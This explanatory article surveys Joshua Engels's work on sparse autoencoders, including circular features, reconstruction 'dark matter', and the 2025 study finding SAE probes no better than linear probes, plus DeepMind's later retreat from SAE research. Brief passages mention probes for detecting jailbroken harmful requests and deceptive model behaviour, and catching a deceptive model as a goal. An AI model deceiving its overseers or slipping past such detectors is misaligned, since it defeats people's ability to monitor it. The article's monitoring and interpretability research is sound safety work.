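# Joshua Engels on whether sparse autoencoders are useful for practical interpretability

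## What sparse autoencoders do, and Engels's early work on them

Joshua Engels is a research scientist on the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind and a former PhD student in Max Tegmark's group at MIT, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Much of his work at MIT concerned the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for finding out which concepts a language model represents internally. The question is whether SAEs let people do anything useful with a model that simpler methods do not do as well. Engels co-led a study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), that gave a largely negative answer for one common task. In his earlier papers, however, he treated SAEs as worth using and improving.

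### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and a few thousand in the larger models that Engels studied.

Interpreting activations one neuron at a time mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so no short label fits it. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give superposition as one hypothesised cause. On this account, a network represents more concepts (which researchers call features) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space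 can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly perpendicular, and the interference between them stays small as long as few features are present at once. A single neuron's activation then includes small contributions from many features.

If that picture is right, researchers should look for the set of directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model. Their paper and the one by Huben and colleagues prompted most of the later work.

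### From an activation to latents and back

An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the general form as follows, with $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation:

$$\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{dec})+\mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

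$$\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder. It computes one score for each dictionary entry, or latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each surviving score by that latent's direction (a column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$) and adds up the results. The $\mathbf{b}$ terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

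$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + S(\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce. $S$ penalizes having many active latents. SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$ and $S$. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest scores and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE keeps any score above a learned threshold and adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. The SAE's sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of active latents per token.

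A two-dimensional toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.28, 1.54). The first two latents reproduce it exactly, with strengths 1.28 and 1.54. The third alone, at strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6), which misses by (0.08, −0.06), a squared error of 0.01. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty for each active latent. With a penalty of 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the exact reconstruction and 0.11 for the approximate one, so training favours the single latent. With a penalty of 0.001, the losses are 0.002 and 0.011, so training favours the exact reconstruction. A real dictionary has from about 16,000 to millions of entries.

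Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a latent and writes a label for it, such as "mentions of living rooms". To grade the label automatically, researchers give it to a language model and ask the model to predict which new passages will activate the latent.

### What to check an SAE against

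A plausible label does not show that the language model itself uses the concept, and Kantamneni and colleagues note that nobody has a ground truth for the concepts a model uses. Most researchers have therefore evaluated SAEs with indirect measures. One is the reconstruction error, and another is how much the model's cross-entropy loss (how badly it predicts the next token) rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. That rise can be large. With one SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

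The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can test SAEs on artificial data whose features they chose themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. This raises concerns about SAE training, but the result may not apply to real language models, whose features may be arranged quite differently.

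Researchers can also test whether an SAE helps with a task that has a measurable result. The most important such task for Engels's later view is probing, which means training a simple classifier on activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation, whereas an SAE probe uses a small number of latents. The linear probe is the baseline, the standard method that an SAE probe has to beat.

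The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives two positive examples 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones 0.6 and 0.2, it orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### Circles for days and months

Engels's first SAE paper, from May 2024, used SAEs for discovery. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) first titled it *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then changed the title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* after researchers debated the word "linear". They questioned the common assumption that every feature is a single direction, and asked whether some features need two or more dimensions. They counted a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or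 shift of the axes could split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this condition because they are two separate quantities, while a circle passes because a point's horizontal position on it constrains its vertical one.

Each latent in an SAE has a single direction, which turned out to help in finding features that occupy a plane. Two latents could span a plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every point in it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is more likely to use many latents, each pointing towards a different part of the plane. Engels and his co-authors therefore grouped latents with similar directions, switched off all latents outside a group, and looked at the shape of the remaining reconstructions. In GPT-2 they found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century arranged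 in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for days and months.

They spotted these circles by eye. When they ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by numerical measures of how well each met their condition, the three circles came 9th, 28th and 15th, so the measures narrowed the search, but a person still had to look through the candidates. They could not say why they had found so few other interpretable cases.

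They tested whether models use the circles with tasks such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly; Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then trained a probe that maps the activation on the day's name to a point on a circle, moved that point to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day, which is good evidence that both models use the circle on this task. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding such a shape doesn't prove that a model can use it.

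The main experiments used a probe trained for the purpose, not an SAE. In a further test on Mistral 7B, Engels and his co-authors used the plane that the SAE had found. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the old answer and the new one, with a more negative number meaning a more successful intervention. At layer 8, where they had trained both, the ordinary probe reached −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. At layer 6, without retraining, the probe reached 0.029, which is no effect, and the SAE plane −2.32. They took this as "intriguing evidence" that the SAE had perhaps found something truer, or at least more robust. The test covered only one concept in one model, but it compared the SAE directly with a simpler method, and the SAE did better at layer 6, the harder case.

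Later work challenges a smaller claim in the paper, that the circle might represent time continuously. Phrases like "very early on Monday" had suggested this by shifting Mistral's activations slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day moved the model's prediction of an hour by less than 0.02 hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Their results don't contradict the circular arrangement or the evidence that models compute with it.

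Engels also tried to build an SAE that would find planes and circles without a separate discovery step. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, he describes several months of work on this with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, which produced no compelling results.

### The part that SAEs miss

By the autumn of 2024 Engels had turned to the reconstruction error. Researchers at OpenAI had found that it shrinks as the dictionary grows but appears to level off above zero, which would mean that size alone cannot finish the job. Engels, Smith and Tegmark borrowed the astronomers' term "dark matter" for the missing part and split it in two:

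$$\mathbf{x}-\text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{e}$$

Here $\mathbf{B}$ is the fixed matrix that best predicts the error from the activation. The predictable part, $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$, is the linear error, and the remainder, $\mathbf{e}$, is the nonlinear error. They fitted $\mathbf{B}$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using public SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for Llama 3.1 8B.

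$\mathbf{B}$ explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It would have explained none if the errors were random noise. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Engels and his coauthors interpret these results to mean that an SAE consistently leaves out whole regions of the activation space.

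In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same fraction of the activation's variance as the dictionaries grew at fixed sparsity. Some invented figures show how this can happen while the total error falls. If a small SAE misses 30% of the variance and half of that is linearly predictable, the nonlinear part is 15%. If a larger one misses 20% and a quarter of that is predictable, the nonlinear part is still 15%. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with size, though few SAEs were available there to judge by. Engels and his coauthors assumed that it would stay flat for still larger SAEs.

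They suspected that the nonlinear error contained something other than features the SAE had yet to learn. Training new SAEs on each part of the error gave some support for this, though the differences were modest. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated tests of interpretability. The nonlinear error still damaged the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

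Two attempts to reduce the error had little effect. A slower, more thorough way of choosing which latents to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model could be used to predict at most about a tenth of the total error. Engels and his coauthors still concluded that there was "still room to make SAEs better, not just bigger".

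### Cheaper SAEs, and models fitted to them

Two further papers tried to reduce the compute SAEs need and make their reconstructions more faithful. Compute was a problem because of the number of features to be learned. Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and estimated that orders of magnitude more features remained. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) divided the dictionary among many small "expert" SAEs. A router, which is a small trained network, sends each activation to one expert, so the encoder doesn't have to compute a score for every latent. On GPT-2 small, a Switch SAE could often match the reconstruction error of an ordinary TopK SAE with about a tenth of the training compute. However, features that occur in activations sent to different experts have to be learned more than once,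 and 5% to 10% of latents were nearly exact copies of others. With the same number of latents, the Switch SAE also reconstructed activations less well than the TopK SAE.

In the other paper, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) reversed the usual procedure by leaving a finished SAE unchanged and adjusting the language model around it. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. They trained the model with the SAE inserted to make the same predictions as the original model without it. On the Gemma SAEs, this removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss caused by inserting the SAE. It also reached a given loss 2 to 20 times faster than training the SAE itself towards the same goal, although on one of the two models tested, training the SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

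The other gains were uneven. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, the score for removing spurious correlations from a classifier rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and the accuracy of probes built on a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. The interpretability of the latents did not change. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people usually want to understand the model they already have, while this method explains a slightly altered one.

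### How Engels later joined the pieces

Engels collected most of this work in his Master of Science thesis at MIT, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, dated May 2025. The thesis starts with the circles, then covers the probing experiments, whose negative results he takes to "suggest limitations in SAEs for capturing the true ontology of language models". Next are the chapters on dark matter and low-rank adaptation, which he describes as "motivated by the aforementioned limitations".

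That order makes sense for a thesis, but the papers appeared in a different one. The dark matter paper came out in October 2024 and the adaptation paper in January 2025, both before the probing study. The first was motivated by the error that levels off and the second by the loss from inserting an SAE. Neither reported a failure at a practical task. At the time, the persistent nonlinear error was a measured defect in a method that Engels and his coauthors were trying to repair, though the later results can make it look like an early sign that SAEs would disappoint.

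In the thesis, Engels also makes a stronger claim about the circles than he and his co-authors made in the paper. He calls them "definitive evidence" that refutes the one-dimensional hypothesis, whereas the paper claimed only preliminary evidence for an alternative account of how activations are built up. He also guesses that the dark matter, the regions SAEs miss, contains dense features, which are present on so many tokens that a sparse code handles them badly. Sun and Stolfo (2025) have since lent this some support in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They found that latents which are active very often have identifiable functions, such as tracking a token's position, and reflect something in the model's activations rather than an accident of training. But they studied features that SAEs do capture, so Engels's guess remains open.

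The early papers include almost no comparisons with methods that don't use an SAE. Mudide and colleagues compared one SAE design with others, and Chen and colleagues compared the same SAE before and after adapting the model. Only the weekday plane in Mistral was compared with a simpler alternative. In a short forum post, Engels later described the downstream performance of SAEs, meaning their results on practical tasks, as "somewhat disappointing".

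## The 2025 test of SAEs against simple classifiers

The comparison missing from Engels's early papers came out of a two-week research sprint at MATS, where he and Subhash Kantamneni, also of MIT, worked under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. In November 2024, Kantamneni and Engels reported encouraging results in *SAE Probing*. Its original title included the question of what SAE probing is good for and the answer "Absolutely something!"

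They had trained probes on more than 60 datasets, using 2 to 1,024 examples per probe. The SAE probe beat the best of five standard methods 27% of the time, and 35% with fewer than 34 examples. These were respectable figures, because they had picked the best standard method by its score on the test data, which gave that method an advantage. The SAE probe looked stronger still when they randomly flipped some of the training labels. With 30% of labels flipped, it beat logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher flip rates it did so on more than 60%.

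The post now opens with a correction. Kantamneni and Engels write that their results were "substantially more negative" after they expanded the work into the full paper, and they withdraw the claim that SAE probes are a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. The biggest change was to the comparison. A method that wins on 27% of tasks helps only if the user can tell beforehand which tasks those are.

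### Why a few latents might help

An SAE loses part of the activation, so a probe trained only on its latents has less information than one trained on the activation itself. With plenty of clean, balanced data, the ordinary probe should do better. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to change when the data were poor. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights. With 20 training examples, many settings of those weights fit the examples perfectly, but most do so by relying on coincidental patterns instead of the concept. If one latent already represents the concept, a probe restricted to a handful of latents has fewer ways to fit such patterns.

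They therefore tested four difficult conditions: few training examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differ systematically from the training data.

### The design

The study used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are about whether a tweet expresses happiness, whether a news story is fake, or whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. For each text, Kantamneni and colleagues took the activation on the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the standard methods did best. They converted it to latents using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection, with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million entries.

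They did not train the SAE probe on the whole dictionary. They kept the $k$ latents with the largest gap between the two classes, where the gap for latent $i$ is

$$\text{gap}_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\,\right|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{+}$ is the latent's average strength over the positive training examples, and $\bar{z}_i^{-}$ is its average over the negative ones. A hypothetical latent that averages 3.0 on positive examples and 0.5 on negative ones has a gap of 2.5. It ranks above one that averages 6.0 and 5.8, which is stronger but has a gap of only 0.2. The SAE probe is a logistic regression on the $k$ chosen latents, where $k$ is 16 or 128.

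Five baselines worked on the raw activation:

- logistic regression;
- logistic regression after compressing the activation to its main components;
- nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small neural network.

Engels devised the main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. A practitioner tries them all, keeps the one with the best AUC on validation data (examples held back from training), and then measures its AUC on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues ran this procedure with the five baselines alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference in test AUC shows how much the SAE probes help the practitioner. The following numbers are invented and show only two baselines.

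| Method | Task A, validation | Task A, test | Task B, validation | Task B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

On task A, the practitioner without SAEs picks logistic regression and gets 0.89. With SAEs, the practitioner picks the SAE probe because it has the higher validation score, and gets 0.87, a loss of 0.02. On task B, the SAE probe is better, but its validation score is lower, so the practitioner stays with logistic regression and gains nothing. The average effect is a loss of 0.01. Someone who picked methods by their test scores would see no change on A and a gain of 0.02 on B, and report an average gain of 0.01 from the same table. Picking by test score can never show a loss, because adding another method cannot lower the highest score.

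Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one will score well on validation data by luck and then do worse on test data. But when they compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, the SAE probe still did worse on average. They also used test scores from the standard condition to choose which SAEs and values of $k$ to carry forward, a small leak that, if anything, helped the SAEs.

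### No average gain

With ample, balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result, and the harder conditions were the more important test.

They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although the procedure selected them on up to 40 datasets in each condition. That count may be inflated for the smallest training sets, where several methods often had perfect validation scores and the tie-breaking rule favoured the SAE probe.

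The quiver does not work when labels are wrong, because the validation labels are wrong too. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared one SAE probe with logistic regression while flipping up to half the training labels, and again found that the SAE probe had no advantage on average. This contradicted the strongest claim in the earlier post, although the SAE and the number of latents were different. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels say that some early SAE wins on very noisy datasets had misled them. Those wins were probably chance, because choosing between methods by validation score did not reliably pick the one that did better on the test set.

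A replication on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave the same overall result for ample data, scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, though SAEs had a few more individual successes. It did not cover shifted test data.

On Gemma, eight datasets had test examples of a different kind from the training examples. Three used translations into other languages, three used altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder versions of existing language tasks. A single SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression. In one such failure, a latent that is active on mentions of living rooms separated English sentences with the phrase from those without it at an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64. Engels had noticed that some latents depend on the language of the text. In a test on translations of "living room" into 15 languages, this latent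 was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one, which a user could not have predicted from its label. The earlier post attributed the failure to the mostly English text on which the Gemma SAEs were trained, in which case SAEs trained on more languages might do better.

Irrelevant latents explained only a little of the drop in AUC on shifted data. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the eight latents in each probe by how relevant their labels seemed, and Kantamneni and colleagues removed the low-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it. Labels were also an unreliable guide to how well a latent would perform. On the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent alone scored 0.648 on the French test, slightly above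 the living-room latent's 0.640.

### Pooling across tokens

These results conflicted with work at Anthropic. In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. That was the only dataset they used, and Kantamneni and colleagues, who did not have access to it, could not rule out that it was one of the few on which SAE probes do better.

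A second difference was that Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text (max-pooling), so their probe drew on the whole text and not just the last token. They did the same for the baseline, taking the highest value of each number in the activation across the text. Max-pooling suits activations poorly because a single number in an activation, unlike a latent, rarely stands for one concept, so its maximum over a text is not very informative.

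Engels ran the multi-token experiments on 60 randomly chosen datasets. With the last token only, SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. With max-pooled latents, they beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. But the SAE probe now had the whole text to work with and the baseline had one token, so Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that could also use every token. It learns two directions, $q$ and $v$, and computes

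$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(X_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{X_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{X_s\cdot q}}$$

where $X_t$ is the activation on token $t$. The direction $v$ reads off the property, and $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, with the weights adding up to 1. If one word in a long passage gives the answer away, the probe can learn to put nearly all the weight there. Once both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. That is still above 2.2%, so pooling did help the SAE probes somewhat, but more than half of the apparent success had come from a weak opponent.

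### Finding faults in datasets

SAE latents come with labels, so they might show a researcher what a classifier relies on even if they don't make it more accurate. Two discoveries by Engels had made explaining classifiers look like the best use for SAE probes.

In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it is mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe could do well without learning anything about style. The latent's automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not reveal this, so Kantamneni and colleagues had to look at the tokens on which the latent was active.

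Nanda then suggested a check without an SAE. The researchers ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it scored highest on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind later cited this result in judging that, even without SAEs, they could plausibly have found the spurious correlations in their own probing experiment.

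The other dataset, CoLA, is a widely used collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the largest SAE is active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activity conflicted with the label did look ungrammatical, including "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and treated the majority vote as correct. The vote differed from 25% of the original labels. CoLA's creators had found a 13% difference in a similar check with human judges, so the models may have been too strict. The earlier post also notes that the models' judgments depended on the wording of the prompt.

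Logistic regression trained on CoLA also flagged mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and Engels had suggested a reason in their first post: one latent has almost no capacity to learn the errors in the labels.

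This is the clearest success for an SAE in the study, but the design of the test partly guarantees it. A classifier that learns to reproduce the labels will do badly on examples whose labels are wrong. The latent, the SAE probe and logistic regression were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done worse than the others where the labels were right. To benefit from the latent's advantage on mislabelled sentences, a researcher would already need to know which sentences those were.

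### The conclusions Kantamneni and Engels drew

In the March 2025 "Takeaways" post, Kantamneni and Engels say they repeatedly found a promising SAE result, worked hard on a baseline, and then saw the SAE's advantage disappear. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

Engels and his co-authors still thought interpretability tasks were the best current case for SAEs. Baselines could find the same faults in datasets, but SAEs made the work considerably easier because websites such as Neuronpedia already offer labels and example texts for public SAEs. An ordinary probe also combines everything it has learned into one score, so they expected their baseline check to miss a misleading cue that was only the second or third most important. An SAE probe might list that cue as a separate latent. They suggested that SAEs might win a benchmark that set many such tasks under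 time pressure, though they had not run one.

Newer SAE designs had not helped much either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider set of tests, and Kantamneni and Engels point out that newer designs brought no consistent improvement on most of its practical tasks. The newer designs had reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity, so that error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Kantamneni and Engels wanted to see SAEs trained directly for practical performance, even if reconstruction became somewhat worse. The comparison could have missed a small real improvement, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the measures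 in SAEBench, rates one form of sparse probing as the most reliable of those measures but reports that even it distinguishes poorly between variants of the same design.

They wrote that, for SAEs in general, there was "not yet much evidence that they are useful in their current form". They thought progress on practical applications was the main way to learn whether an interpretability technique works, and that further work on current SAEs needed more successful applications to justify it. They did not rule out that future forms could be useful, since many scientific advances took years to pay off, and they thought it reasonable for a researcher with a promising direction to keep working on a more ambitious version.

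### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

Goodfire, an interpretability company that releases its own SAEs, later argued that recent evaluations, including this one, had mostly used clean labels and little shift between training and test data, and so might underrate SAEs. The criticism only partly fits this study, which flipped up to half the labels and tested shifted data on only eight datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that more work on the SAE probes might have produced a win. Gallifant and colleagues had reported a win in 2025 by pooling across tokens, using the full dictionary and reducing each latent to on or off, but only against baselines that saw a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-or-off step, it made their SAE probes worse.

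Demian Till raised a deeper problem in a comment under the "Takeaways" post. He imagined an ideal SAE that finds every feature in a layer, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for each latent. He thought it would be extremely valuable for working out how a model computes its answers, but doubted that it would do well on this test. The model may not represent the property being probed for as a direction, at layer 20 or anywhere else, or the property may combine more basic features than the $k$ latents the probe can use. In either case, an ordinary probe can still get a decent answer by combining many weakly related signals. Till concluded that people who planned to use SAEs for probing should take the results seriously, but that the results were less informative about using SAEs to discover how a model works when nobody knows in advance what to look for.

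Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede in the paper that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Another commenter replied to Till that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for unsupervised discovery, a use that *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) also defends. But this commenter had hoped SAEs would be more broadly useful. If SAEs capture the model's own concepts and those are not the concepts people want to detect, they are much less useful in practice. The commenter wanted to see practical tasks that depend on good discovery, so that claims about discovery could be tested too.

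Till also thought it unfair to use the same layer for every task. A concept might correspond to a few latents at layer 12, say, and to none at layer 20, which would hurt an SAE probe more than a baseline. He proposed letting every method in the quiver choose among several layers. The person who replied to him agreed that this was a fair point and that using one layer favours ordinary probes somewhat, but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference. The concern is reasonable, because Kantamneni and colleagues had chosen layer 20 for being where the baselines did best, and Till's experiment would settle it.

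The living-room failure is harder to explain this way. Layer 20 does represent the phrase, and a single latent detects it almost perfectly in English. In the earlier post, ordinary probes had clearly outperformed SAE probes on the translated datasets, so that layer's activations contain information that carries over between languages but that the selected latents did not capture.

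## DeepMind's retreat from SAE research and Engels's view since

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain models' behaviour from their internals, announced in a post that it was cutting back its SAE research. Engels was still at MIT and did not sign the post, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of his co-authors on the probing study, did. The team had run its own study, similar to the probing study, on a single task.

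Smith and colleagues say in the post that they had put a lot of effort into SAEs without knowing how well SAEs worked. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as ambitious as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already let people do something new. So they chose a downstream task, one where success is measured without reference to interpretability, in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

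### Detecting harmful requests

The task was to tell whether a chatbot user was asking for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful prompt still counted as harmful when a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's safety training) succeeded. The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution ones, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. Both sets also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words in the training set or giving synonyms for its key words in the test set.

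Smith and colleagues expected SAE probes to beat linear probes only on new kinds of prompts, where picking up fewer spurious correlations should help. Instead, the linear probe did better on these prompts. Using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, it reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

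The SAEs may have performed worse than the linear probe because of their training data. DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations on general text rather than real conversations, so they could have missed concepts specific to chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the probe. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data worked about as well, and adding the probe's prompts to the SAE training data made no significant difference.

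The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's entire reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar prompts, these probes scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activation. On out-of-distribution prompts, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. So the limit on latents cannot explain the whole failure. Some of the information a probe needs for unfamiliar prompts was in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that Engels had studied in 2024.

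The experiment put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, so no other method could do noticeably better. The team would still have found a close result encouraging if the SAE probe worked in a different way. Second, the SAEs had helped improve the baseline. Among the latents that best separated the two classes, the researchers noticed one for question marks, and realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them either. They weren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, although Nanda's check on general text might have worked.

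### Possible explanations

Smith and colleagues suspected that several things had gone wrong at once. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Or it may be such a combination, but the SAE has learned those concepts in a distorted form or lacks some of them. An SAE may also represent spurious patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so choosing a few latents does not favour the meaningful ones.

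Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts. But if even a well-made SAE doesn't isolate concepts like harmful intent, the method itself is unsuitable for detecting them. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. By the end, the team was no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues raised an objection much like Till's, that a human definition of harm may not match the model's own concept. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of the prompt. That would better test whether SAEs find the model's own concepts, and the result would still be measurable.

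### The decision to cut back

The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It changed course because other evidence also counted against SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had found no consistent advantage for SAE probes across many datasets. Other groups had reported negative results on steering and on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Most of the clear successes involved narrow settings or simple concepts. Smith and colleagues argued that no single failure meant much, since nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. But they also argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

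The DeepMind team's summary of the probing paper was slightly too favourable to SAEs. They wrote that SAE probes had an advantage when labels were highly corrupted, and possibly when data were scarce. This is closer to Kantamneni and Engels's first forum post than to the finished paper, which supports the team's decision slightly more strongly than their summary suggests.

The team stopped trying to understand and improve SAEs, at least for now, and kept them as one tool among several. It speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and it did not claim that they were useless or that nobody should work on them. Smith and colleagues also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They saw one hopeful sign in Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes.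 These had reduced feature absorption, a fault in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Engels later joined the team and co-wrote Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). By then the team had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

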